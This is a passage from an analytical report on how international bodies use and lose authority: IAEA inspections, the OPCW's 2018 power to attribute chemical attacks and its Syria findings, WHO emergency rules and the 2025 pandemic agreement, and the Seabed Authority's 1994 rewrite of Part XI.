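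The agency's record on Iraq is the best evidence that its inspectors do not simply serve Washington. In March 2003 Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. He also said documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger were forgeries. The United States invaded anyway, and its own investigators later found no such programme. In 2005 the Bush administration tried to deny ElBaradei a third term, but too few governments supported it.

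The IAEA's technical findings have held up well in North Korea, Iraq after 1991 and, on the evidence so far, Iran. Governments still used them politically, choosing when to act and against whom. Better inspections could not prevent this, because the Board exists to let governments make those choices.

### The powers that survived

Routine inspection of declared material has survived all of these disputes. Most countries want proof that their neighbours are not building a bomb, and exporters usually demand safeguards before they sell nuclear technology. That demand may be why inspectors can still enter Iran's Bushehr plant, which depends on Russian fuel. The United States also has strong reasons of its own to stay in the agency. It remained a member when it withdrew from many other international bodies in January 2026, and it continued to draft Board resolutions.

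The Board has also kept its power to find a state in non-compliance, though it now uses that power against the votes of Russia and China. A finding needs only a simple majority, so neither they nor the accused state can block it. Requiring two-thirds or unanimity would have made findings much harder to pass. Only 19 of the Board's 35 members supported the finding of June 2025.

The agency's powers have worked less well when they depend on the suspected state's cooperation, because the countries that inspectors most need to search also have the most reason to refuse. Iran twice began applying the Additional Protocol and later stopped. The agency has not demanded a special inspection against a government's will since North Korea refused one in 1993, and its right to do so weakens each year it goes unused.

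The agency has never had the power to punish violations. Its founders left that to the Security Council with the veto intact, which removed the clause that Gromyko had attacked in 1946 and made it easier for both superpowers to join. The referral of 2006 led to sanctions because the Council's permanent members were willing to act together. Twenty years later they were not, so the Council could do little with the Board's report.

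## Chemical weapons: the power to name who used them

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees a treaty that bans chemical weapons for every member, including the great powers. For its first two decades, its inspectors could report that somebody had used a chemical weapon, but they had no mandate of their own to say who. In June 2018 the members gave OPCW staff that power by majority vote, despite Russia's opposition and without amending the treaty.

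### What the members first agreed

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. All of them vote in the Conference of the States Parties, which elects 41 of them to an Executive Council for two-year terms. A Director-General runs the Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors.

Verification starts with each member declaring its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Inspectors then watch their destruction. In 2023 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared, according to EFE's *Diplomática suiza Sabrina Dallafior sustituirá al español Fernando Arias* (2025). Members also declare civilian factories that handle certain chemicals, because an ingredient of printing ink can also be used to make mustard gas. Inspectors routinely visit these factories, but as with nuclear safeguards, they mainly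 check what a state has chosen to declare.

Under the treaty, any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in that state's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, although it may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours. Few international bodies have such a strong right of inspection on paper, yet no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments probably fear that a search would find nothing and embarrass them, or that the accused state would demand one in return.

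### The removal of José Bustani

The first Director-General was José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat. The members renewed his term by acclamation in May 2000. In February 2002 the United States, the largest contributor, asked him to resign. It accused him of mismanaging finances, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani has said the real reason was his attempt to bring Iraq into the convention, since inspections there would have weakened the American case for war.

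*Judgment No. 2232* of the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes in many international organisations, describes how the United States had Bustani dismissed. In March 2002 a US no-confidence motion won 17 votes in the Executive Council, with 5 against and 18 abstentions. The motion failed because it needed two-thirds of all Council members, so abstentions had the same effect as votes against. The United States then asked for a special session of the Conference, where only votes for and against count towards the two-thirds majority. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

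Bustani sued. The OPCW argued that no tribunal could review his dismissal because it was a political decision, but the judges disagreed. They called the stated reason, a "lack of confidence", extremely vague. They reasoned that a fixed term protects the head of an organisation from pressure only if the members cannot end it whenever they like. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body.

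In 2003 the tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his pay until May 2005 and €50,000 for moral injury. He had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW already had a new Director-General. The ruling gives later heads a legal argument that Bustani lacked, but they know that a single powerful member, the United States, had him removed in under two months, and that the OPCW, not the United States, had to pay the damages.

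### From fact-finding to blame

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which were taken out of the country to be destroyed, but reports of new attacks continued. In 2014 the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission with a mandate to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them.

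The UN Security Council added that step in 2015, with Russia's support, by creating a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW. The mechanism found Syrian forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and for the use of sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also blamed the Islamic State group for two attacks. Russia rejected the methods behind the findings against Syria and vetoed the mechanism's renewal. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons, notes that the November 2017 veto followed the finding on Khan Shaykhun.

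In March 2018 attackers used a nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and in April dozens of people died in an attack on Douma in Syria. Britain and 11 other countries then requested a special session of the Conference, and more than 64 countries approved the request (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). The British government pointed out that it was the first session called at a member's request since 2002, when Bustani was removed (Parallel Parliament, 2018, *Chemical Weapons Convention*).

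Members defeated five proposed amendments and passed the British draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The decision, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), requires the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria in cases where the fact-finding mission has found use or likely use and the joint mechanism has not reported. Elsewhere, the Director-General may help to identify perpetrators only if a state asks for help after an attack on its own territory. The Secretariat reports its findings to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General but cannot punish anyone.

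Morse and Keohane call this regime shifting. Governments that could not get past a veto in the Security Council took the same task to an institution where no government had a veto. They also used pooling to increase delegation, because a majority vote gave an independent staff the power to make findings that the minority did not want.

### Russia's objection and the majority's reply

Russia maintained that attribution "goes beyond the mandate of the OPCW", as AOL's *Chemical weapons watchdog given extra powers after UK pressure* (2018) reports. It argued that this power required an amendment to the convention, and a single negative vote can block an amendment. It also argued that only the Security Council may decide who is responsible for a threat to peace. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) adds that the Conference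 had no right to judge the work of the joint mechanism, which it had neither created nor supervised. Syria's *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh* (2018) called the decision politicised and said it had no legal basis in the convention.

The majority replied in the decision itself by listing the articles it relied on. The Conference may decide on any matter within the scope of the convention and must review compliance. The Secretariat carries out verification and must tell the Council about doubts it cannot resolve. In grave cases the Conference must inform the Security Council, which suggests that the drafters expected the OPCW to reach its own conclusions first. The decision also cites a paragraph of the treaty's verification annex that requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report any information that might identify the origin of the weapon.

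That paragraph is the majority's best evidence, and the decision follows it closely, telling the Secretariat to identify perpetrators by reporting information relevant to the weapons' origin. But a weapon's origin doesn't establish who fired it, and a state that accepted reporting on origin in 1993 could fairly say that it had never accepted the naming of perpetrators. Russia's point about the Security Council is weaker. The UN Charter gives the Council primary, not sole, responsibility for peace, and a finding without a penalty leaves the Council's powers intact. Russia had also accepted attribution in 2015, when it could veto the investigators' renewal, so its objection in 2018 seems to have been at least partly to losing that control.

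The Conference could, with the General Assembly's permission, ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on the question. It has not done so, and the vote still decides the matter.

### What the investigators found

The new Investigation and Identification Team decides whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that a particular party carried out an attack, a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. By January 2026 it had named perpetrators in seven cases across five reports, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* (2026). It attributed six to Syrian government forces and one to Islamic State. The first report, in 2020, covered three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. In the fifth, issued more than nine years after the attack it covered, the team blamed a Syrian air force helicopter for dropping a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016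 and injuring 35 named people, according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* (2026).

The hardest dispute was over Douma. In 2019 leaked documents showed that some OPCW inspectors doubted whether the chlorine cylinders found there had fallen from the air, and critics accused managers of suppressing their view. In 2020 Russia tried to have Bustani brief the Security Council in support of these inspectors, but Western members voted to stop him. The Director-General stood by the fact-finding report, and in 2023 the OPCW's attribution team blamed the Syrian air force. Whoever was right about the cylinders, the OPCW handled the internal disagreement badly, which matters because its findings depend on trust in its experts.

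### The end of consensus

The convention requires the Conference to seek consensus and to vote only if another 24 hours of talks fail. Members seldom needed to vote before 2018. In November 2018, opponents of attribution forced a vote on the budget that would fund the investigators, and they lost. The Conference later voted on Syria and on appointments to the Council.

Three votes mark the main conflicts. The figures for the 2021 suspension of Syria's rights come from Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Votes to Suspend Syria's Rights*.

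| Conference decision | For | Against | Abstained | Support among votes for and against | Support if abstentions counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002: dismiss Bustani | 48 | 7 | 43 | 87% | 49% |
| 2018: identify perpetrators | 82 | 24 | 26 | 77% | 62% |
| 2021: suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | 85% | 64% |

All three decisions passed easily under the treaty's rule, but none would have reached two-thirds if abstentions had counted, as they do in the Executive Council. The 82 states that created the new power were also well under half of the membership. Many states preferred not to take a side, which matters to a body that relies on their cooperation. That does not make the decisions unlawful, since every member had accepted the voting rule when it joined.

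Members still make some decisions by consensus. OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) shows that they adopted the budget without a vote, though Russia "dissociated" itself, which let it record its dissent without blocking the decision. China, Iran and Russia did the same over the annual report, as did the United States over Iran's election to the Council. A working group on the election rules could not agree on any recommendation.

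### Syria's vote and Russia's seat

In July 2020, after the findings on Ltamenah, the Council set Syria a deadline to declare its remaining weapons and production sites. Syria did not comply. The convention expressly allows the Conference to suspend a member's rights in such a case, so the legal basis was much firmer than in 2018. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office, according to Diplomat Magazine. No member had received this penalty before. It showed Syria's isolation, but the government still did not provide a complete declaration.

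Russia lost its place on the Executive Council in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. It received 65 votes, one fewer than it needed. It failed again in each of the next three years, winning only 46 votes in November 2026, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). Russia now attends the Council as an observer. It probably lost more votes because of the war and the Salisbury attack than because of its opposition to attribution.

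Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that members of one military alliance would now hold more than a third of the Council (TASS, *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*, 2026). The complaint has some substance. More than a third of the 41 seats is at least 14, and 14 members acting together can block any substantive decision, since these need 28 votes. Under the convention, each region also designates its own Council members, and one Eastern European seat should as a rule go to the country with the region's most significant chemical industry. Russia regards that seat as its own. However, the region could not agree on its candidates, so somebody had to choose between them.

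### After the fall of Assad

Rebels overthrew Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's mission to the OPCW said these included 54 aerial bombs like those used at Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used in Ghouta in 2013, according to SANA's *بعثة سوريا لدى منظمة الحظر* (2026). The new government has an interest in blaming Assad, but the weapons' existence confirms that his declaration was false, and the match with Ltamenah supports the team's first report.

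Under the 2021 decision, Syria could regain its rights only after completing every measure the Council had demanded, which could have taken years. In November 2025 the Conference therefore allowed the Council to restore them on the basis of progress. The new decision, OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), states that it sets no precedent, and Brazil dissociated itself from it. DW reported that the Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, with 67 co-sponsors.

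In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The bombs were empty. Of the 26 questions about Syria's original declaration, 19 remained open. Assad's government had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW suspected about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

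The OPCW then ran short of money. In November 2026 the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget, had not arrived. She asked every division to pause operations from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). An outside expert said in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) that the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution by October. If so, it owed €13.6 million, about two-thirds of the missing money. Deployments to Syria were among the activities at risk.

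### More effective and less accepted

The 2018 vote made the OPCW better able to establish who was responsible for chemical attacks. Without it, the inquiry would have ended with the Russian veto, and nobody at the OPCW would have had a mandate to say who attacked Ltamenah or Douma. European governments have sanctioned Syrian officials and scientists over chemical weapons, and UN investigators can use the OPCW team's evidence.

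There is much less evidence that the new power changed what governments do. All seven attacks took place before the vote, so the findings cannot show whether the prospect of being named deters anyone. Fighting in Syria also declined after 2018, which could by itself explain a fall in chemical attacks. The Assad government gave up nothing because of the findings, and inspectors gained access to its hidden weapons only when the government fell.

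The power has also stayed narrow. Ukraine accuses Russian troops of using toxic chemicals at the front and wants the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*. The OPCW has confirmed a toxic substance in samples from Ukraine, but it has a standing team to assign blame only for Syria.

Russia, China and Iran accept the organisation less than they did before 2018, and they now dispute its budget, reports and elections. Yet this opposition has not obviously spread. In 2018, 50 states voted against or abstained, compared with 49 in 2021, and no member has left. Russia still runs for the Council every year, which suggests that it does not reject the organisation's authority altogether. In Zürn's terms, Russia's challenge has so far been mostly reformist, though it denies that the investigative team has any right to exist.

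The majority was right that it could outvote Russia, but it could not make the United States, its largest contributor, pay its dues. The United States had co-sponsored the attribution decision in 2018, and eight years later its unpaid dues threatened the work in Syria more directly than any vote Russia had lost.

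## Health emergencies: the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the UN's agency for public health. During an outbreak it collects reports, assesses the danger and recommends a response. Unlike the nuclear and chemical inspectorates, it has no right to enter a country and search, yet it has met opposition from a much wider public than they have. In 2025 an Australian parliamentary committee examined changes to the WHO's outbreak rules. The committee received 307 submissions, including four bulk campaigns with more than 14,000 entries in total, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*.

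The WHO has never had the power to impose lockdowns or compulsory vaccination, though many opponents fear that it could. The pandemic agreement that its members adopted in May 2025 expressly denies it that power.

### What the WHO may do in an outbreak

The WHO's emergency powers come from the International Health Regulations, which its members rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic. A government that finds an outbreak which might become an international emergency must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The Regulations then give the organisation three main powers:

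- It may use outside reports, such as news stories or warnings from doctors. It must first ask the government concerned to verify them. If the government rejects its offer to work together, the WHO may share what it knows with other states when the risk justifies this.
- Its Director-General may declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting the affected state and a committee of experts. The decision is the Director-General's alone. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one over mpox although most of the committee had advised against it.
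- It may issue temporary recommendations, for instance on screening travellers or isolating patients. They are not binding, and they lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them.

The WHO cannot demand samples, punish a government for hiding an outbreak, or order a country to open or close its borders. If a country restricts travel more than the WHO advises, the WHO can ask the country to give its scientific reasons and to reconsider. New Vision, a Ugandan newspaper, describes the WHO under the Regulations as a secretariat that cannot compel countries to act.

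A declaration still prompts donors to release money and health ministries to activate their emergency plans. This authority is mostly epistemic, and it depends less on the legal text than on who is willing to listen. In 2003, before the present Regulations existed, Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland publicly criticised China for concealing SARS, and the WHO advised travellers to avoid Toronto. No rule expressly allowed either step. Canada protested, but many travellers stayed away.

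### Two opposite complaints about COVID-19

On 31 December 2019 WHO staff noticed a statement from health officials in Wuhan about a cluster of pneumonia cases. They asked the Chinese government for details and got a reply on 3 January. The expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether this was an emergency. Tedros flew to Beijing, praised the government's response, and declared an emergency on 30 January.

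Critics, especially in the United States, accused the WHO of deferring to China. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded in 2021 that Tedros could have declared the emergency at least a week earlier. But it found that most governments did little in the month after he declared it, and that the Regulations slowed the WHO down.

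Tedros had a reason to be polite, since his staff could learn about the virus in China only with the government's permission. An international team reached Wuhan to study the origins of the virus more than a year after the first cases, but Chinese officials did not hand over the raw data on the earliest patients. Tedros then complained publicly. Nobody can show whether a sharper tone in January 2020 would have produced more information or none.

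The opposite complaint was that the WHO had too much power. Governments closed schools, confined people to their homes and required vaccination for some jobs, and ministers often cited WHO advice. People who hated these measures came to blame the WHO for them. But governments evidently did not feel bound by its advice on travel. In January 2020 the WHO advised against travel restrictions, and the next day the United States barred most foreign travellers from China. Many other governments then imposed restrictions too.

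A weaker version of the complaint is more reasonable. Where ministers defer to the WHO, its advice influences how people live, and those people cannot vote it out. The WHO could therefore be too weak to deal with a government that withheld data and still be quite influential in countries that trusted it.

### From proposal to adoption

Charles Michel, then President of the European Council, proposed a pandemic treaty in November 2020, and more than 20 national leaders endorsed the idea in March 2021. The WHO's members set up a negotiating body that December. At the same time, they negotiated changes to the Regulations. Governments submitted more than 300 proposals, and the members adopted a much shorter list on 1 June 2024.

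The treaty took longer. In May 2024 WHO published a draft and admitted that negotiators had not reached consensus. They met six more times before they had a text. On 19 May 2025 Slovakia, whose government was hostile to the agreement, insisted on a vote in committee. The committee voted 124 to none in favour, with 11 abstentions, including Italy, Poland, Russia and Iran. Another 59 countries, including the United States, were absent. These figures come from *After 4 years of negotiations, World Health Assembly adopts toothless Pandemic Agreement* (2025), a report on the socialist website WSWS. The full Assembly, in which every member has a seat, adopted the agreement by consensus the day after the vote.

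### The claim about lockdowns

During the talks, politicians and campaigners in many countries warned that the WHO would gain power over national health policy. In March 2023 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that countries should not cede authority to the WHO, and Tedros replied that they were not doing so.

The fear had some basis in the parallel talks on the Regulations. PAHO (2023), from the Pan American Health Organization, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, lists two proposals to delete the word "non-binding" from the definitions of WHO recommendations. The members did not adopt them. Gript, an Irish outlet critical of the treaty, says pressure from member states and legal observers led to the removal of contested provisions from earlier drafts.

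The British minister Ashley Dalton gave a different account, telling Parliament in the Department of Health and Social Care's *International Health Regulations amendments* (2025) that nobody had ever proposed letting the WHO impose domestic decisions such as lockdowns. This is true only in the sense that the WHO would still have had no means of enforcement. A binding recommendation would have created a duty under international law, so a citizen who read the proposals in 2023 could reasonably worry about them. But anyone who claimed that the texts members adopted let the WHO impose such decisions was wrong.

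The pandemic agreement addresses the claim directly. Under Article 22.2, as reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), nothing in the agreement gives the WHO Secretariat or its Director-General "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. The article also explicitly bars the Secretariat from requiring the measures that people feared, namely banning or accepting travellers, making vaccination compulsory or imposing a lockdown.

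The clause covers only the Secretariat, not the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of states that will run the agreement. The Conference can amend the agreement by a three-quarters vote, but an amendment binds only the states that accept it. The Conference may also let technical annexes take effect for every party that does not object within six months. Its guidelines on preventing pandemics are not binding. It could not use any of these powers to order a lockdown in a country that refused.

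Other provisions are just as limited. States share technology only on terms they have willingly agreed to, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides consent. A committee will review how countries carry out the agreement, but its work must be "non-punitive". A party may leave after two years, on one year's notice. Because of these limits, a World Socialist Web Site (WSWS) headline called the agreement toothless, while critics on the right were calling it a seizure of power.

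### Pathogens in return for vaccines

The agreement's one substantial new burden concerns the exchange of pathogens for medical products. Countries want early access to samples of a new virus and to its genetic sequence, which a company can use to design a vaccine. But a country that shares them may not be able to buy the vaccine.

Indonesia made this an international issue in 2007, when it stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO laboratories after an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on an influenza framework under which companies promise some of their products in return for using the samples. The framework did not cover coronaviruses. At the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a COVID-19 vaccine.

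Article 12 would extend the idea to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Countries would share samples and sequences quickly, and participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts with the WHO. In a pandemic emergency, each manufacturer would aim to give the WHO access to 20 per cent of its production as it was made, at least half of it free and the rest at affordable prices. A company making 100 million doses a month would aim to provide about 20 million, at least 10 million of them free. The WHO would distribute them according to risk and need.

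The negotiators could not agree on how this would work, so they left the details to an annex. Under the Assembly's resolution adopting the treaty (WHO, 2025), the annex was due in May 2026, and no state can sign the treaty until the Assembly has approved the annex. Sixty states must then ratify the treaty before it takes effect.

One dispute is about anonymous access to genetic sequences. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want to let researchers and companies use the data without identifying themselves. Developing countries answer that a company can't be held to its obligations unless it is known to have used the data. Scientists reasonably want open databases, because registration can slow research in the first days of an outbreak. But a system that cannot identify its users would largely depend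 on them to meet their obligations voluntarily.

Countries also disagree about the contracts. Some want complete standard contracts in the annex, while others would set only minimum requirements and let the WHO negotiate with each manufacturer (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). More than 80 states, many of them African, submitted draft contracts in December 2025. By July 2026, the African countries and the European Union had each proposed a full model. Both models include a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO, but they differ on where samples and data should be kept and when a user begins to owe something in return.

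Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September the delegates had not settled even the list of pathogens. They were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and whether to exclude influenza. Some delegations told his organisation, the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, that they saw no reason to hurry. They have a point, since a country that accepts a weak annex gives up its main bargaining leverage.

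On 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave the negotiators another year. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat, joined the leadership of the talks in the autumn. The ninth round ended on 13 November without an agreed text. According to *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (Boursorama, 2026), the co-chairs spoke of significant progress and planned three more rounds before the new deadline of May 2027. As of December 2026, therefore, no country has signed the pandemic agreement, and it is not binding on any country.

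### Opting out of the amended Regulations

The June 2024 amendments to the Regulations took effect much sooner, on 19 September 2025, because members did not have to ratify them. Under the WHO's constitution, a treaty such as the pandemic agreement binds only states that ratify it, but regulations bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline (Munoz Tellez, 2025, *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*).

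The amendments to the International Health Regulations introduce a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert for a disease that is spreading, or is likely to spread, widely across countries. The disease must also threaten to overwhelm health systems and disrupt society or the economy, and require a coordinated international response. The amendments also aim to improve access to vaccines and treatments. Munoz Tellez maintains that they give the WHO no new powers, and the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* confirms that recommendations remain non-binding.

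The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, according to ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025). Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said the amendments would let an unelected organisation order lockdowns and travel restrictions, but their text does not support this claim.

Several other states opted out too. WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization*, a presentation from after Palestine joined the Regulations in December 2025, shows three versions in force at once:

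| Version of the Regulations | Parties | Which states |
|---|---|---|
| With the 2014, 2022 and 2024 amendments | 184 | All others |
| With the 2014 and 2022 amendments | 9 | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, Philippines, United States |
| With the 2014 amendments only | 4 | Iran, Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovakia |

Not all of these states object to the WHO. Brazil's ambassador co-chairs the talks on the annex, and Canada later accepted the 2024 amendments, which took effect there in May 2026. A government can reject amendments to gain time to consult its parliament, then withdraw the rejection later. The European Union struggled to keep its members united. In May 2025 the Council of the European Union (2025) invited them to accept the amendments "without reservations" where they touched on common EU rules, but five of them appear in the lower rows of the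 table.

The opt-out let 184 parties move ahead without waiting for the other 13. In the next pandemic, however, the Director-General could declare a pandemic emergency that has no legal effect for the United States. Since the WHO's recommendations are not binding, this may matter less than whether governments share information. Counting silence as consent also lets critics object that the process is undemocratic, because a country can acquire new duties without a vote in parliament. Some national constitutions prevent this. Germany, for example, needed a law to approve the amendments.

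### The American and Argentine withdrawals

In 2020 Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the WHO, but Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect. Trump ordered it again on 20 January 2025. He cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, its lack of independence from member states, and US payments far larger than China's.

The independent panel's findings support part of the first complaint. The complaint about money is weaker. The United States paid 22 per cent of the compulsory membership fees and China about 15 per cent, under a formula based mainly on national income. Most of the gap in total payments came from voluntary contributions, which the United States could have cut without leaving the organization.

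The WHO's constitution has no procedure for withdrawal. When several communist countries walked out around 1950, the organisation treated them as inactive members, and they later returned. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided it paid what it owed for the current year. It regards its withdrawal as effective from 22 January 2026, but left about $260 million in fees unpaid.

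Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would also leave, about two weeks after Trump's order, which fits the finding that states are more likely to leave when others have done so. President Javier Milei's spokesman blamed the WHO for the country's long lockdown in 2020, which the previous Argentine government had ordered, and said Argentina would not let an international body interfere with its sovereignty. In May 2025 Kennedy invited other health ministers to work with the United States outside the WHO, so the two withdrawals may lead to a rival body.

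The United States had been the WHO's largest donor, while Argentina paid only a few million dollars a year. The Assembly cut the proposed budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. It also raised membership fees by 20 per cent, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). Pharmaceutical Technology reported that China was set to become the largest contributor, which was awkward for the US government because it had accused the WHO of being too close to Beijing.

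The WHO halved its senior management team, and in November 2025 it expected to lose roughly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. Other donors were also cutting aid, so the American withdrawal did not cause all the job losses. But the remaining members' decision to pay higher fees suggests they still wanted the organisation to work.

### Whether the denial clause worked

The clause gave governments that wanted the agreement something to show their voters. No country voted against the text, and sceptical governments such as Italy's and Slovakia's only abstained. But the agreement had many other safeguards, and the United States was already leaving the WHO before the negotiators finished, so we cannot tell from the vote how much difference the clause made.

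There is little sign that the clause persuaded determined opponents. Kennedy repeated the lockdown claim two months after the Assembly adopted the agreement, although he was attacking the Regulations, where the clause does not apply. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the WHO, quotes the clause correctly but objects to the vaccine contracts and the lack of a binding vote in Parliament. This is only one article, but its criticism is more accurate than the lockdown claim, and a denial clause cannot answer it. Who delivers the reassurance may also matter, since in the survey experiments described earlier, international organisations defending themselves were less persuasive than governments.

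The clause barely changed the WHO's legal powers, because it denied the organisation a power it had never had. It does the most harm by saying that the WHO cannot require countries to accept travellers. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days, against the WHO's advice. A government that expects such bans has a reason to delay its next report. The WHO could weaken that reason if it could have unjustified bans lifted, but the clause denies it that power under the agreement, just as it denies it the power to impose lockdowns.

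The clause also does not help resolve the dispute that is holding up the treaty. It reassures people who think the WHO might do too much, but many developing countries fear that the WHO's contracts with manufacturers will be too weak to get them vaccines.

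## Deep-sea mining: the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority in Kingston, Jamaica, decides who may explore and mine the ocean floor beyond national waters. Governments agreed to create it in 1982, when many expected a mining industry to start soon. By late 2026 nobody had mined there commercially, and the United States, which has never joined the Authority, was preparing to issue its own permits.

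Companies mainly want polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock on the seabed that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Most planned mines are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

### The common heritage of humankind

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, warned that technologically advanced countries might divide the seabed among themselves. He proposed treating it as the common heritage of humankind. The UN General Assembly adopted this principle in 1970 with no votes against, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made it a treaty obligation in 1982.

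Under Articles 136 and 137, in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, no state may claim sovereignty over the international seabed, and no state, company or person may appropriate any part of it. All rights in its minerals belong to humankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority acts. On the high seas, by contrast, a fishing boat from any country may keep what it catches.

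The Authority has three main powers:

- It licenses exploration and mining. A company needs a contract with the Authority and a member state to sponsor and supervise it. Applicants for nodules have generally had to offer two areas of similar value, one of which the Authority reserves for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own planned mining company.
- It can charge royalties and must share the proceeds fairly among states, with particular regard to developing countries.
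- It sets environmental rules for the whole industry.

The International Seabed Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), but has never authorised commercial mining.

### The terms that industrial states refused

The United States voted for the 1970 declaration but against the Convention, which passed in 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. President Reagan accepted most of its rules on navigation and fishing but rejected Part XI, on seabed mining, because it would limit production, make companies share their technology and let other states amend the rules without American consent. Britain and West Germany also refused to sign, and several other industrial states signed without ratifying.

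By late 1993, 60 states had ratified the Convention, enough for it to enter into force a year later. Nearly all were developing countries, so the Authority was about to open without most of the states that could pay for it or mine. Metal prices had also disappointed, and *The common heritage of mankind* (1993), a law journal article, put easy recovery of seabed metals "many years away". There was little reason to defend detailed rules for an industry that had not appeared. In July 1994 governments adopted an agreement that rewrote Part XI:

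| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise on fair terms if it is not on the open market | No compulsory transfer |
| Votes in the 36-member Council | Larger majorities for more sensitive decisions, with no veto for groups of states | Usually two-thirds, but most of any one chamber can block a decision |
| Production | Ceilings to protect mines on land | No ceilings |
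| The Enterprise | Members must help to finance its first mine | No duty to finance it, and it starts with joint ventures |
| Later amendments | A review conference could bind states that disagreed | That procedure no longer applies |

The agreement dropped the technology rule by stating that the relevant article "shall not apply" (ChanRobles' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI of the Convention*). The new voting rule divided the Council into chambers. The largest consumers of the minerals, the largest investors and the largest exporters each form a chamber of four, so three big consumers can block a decision that the other 33 members support. The members still pooled authority but gave small groups a veto.

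The 1994 agreement also made mining applications hard to reject. If the Authority's expert commission recommends approving one, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber.

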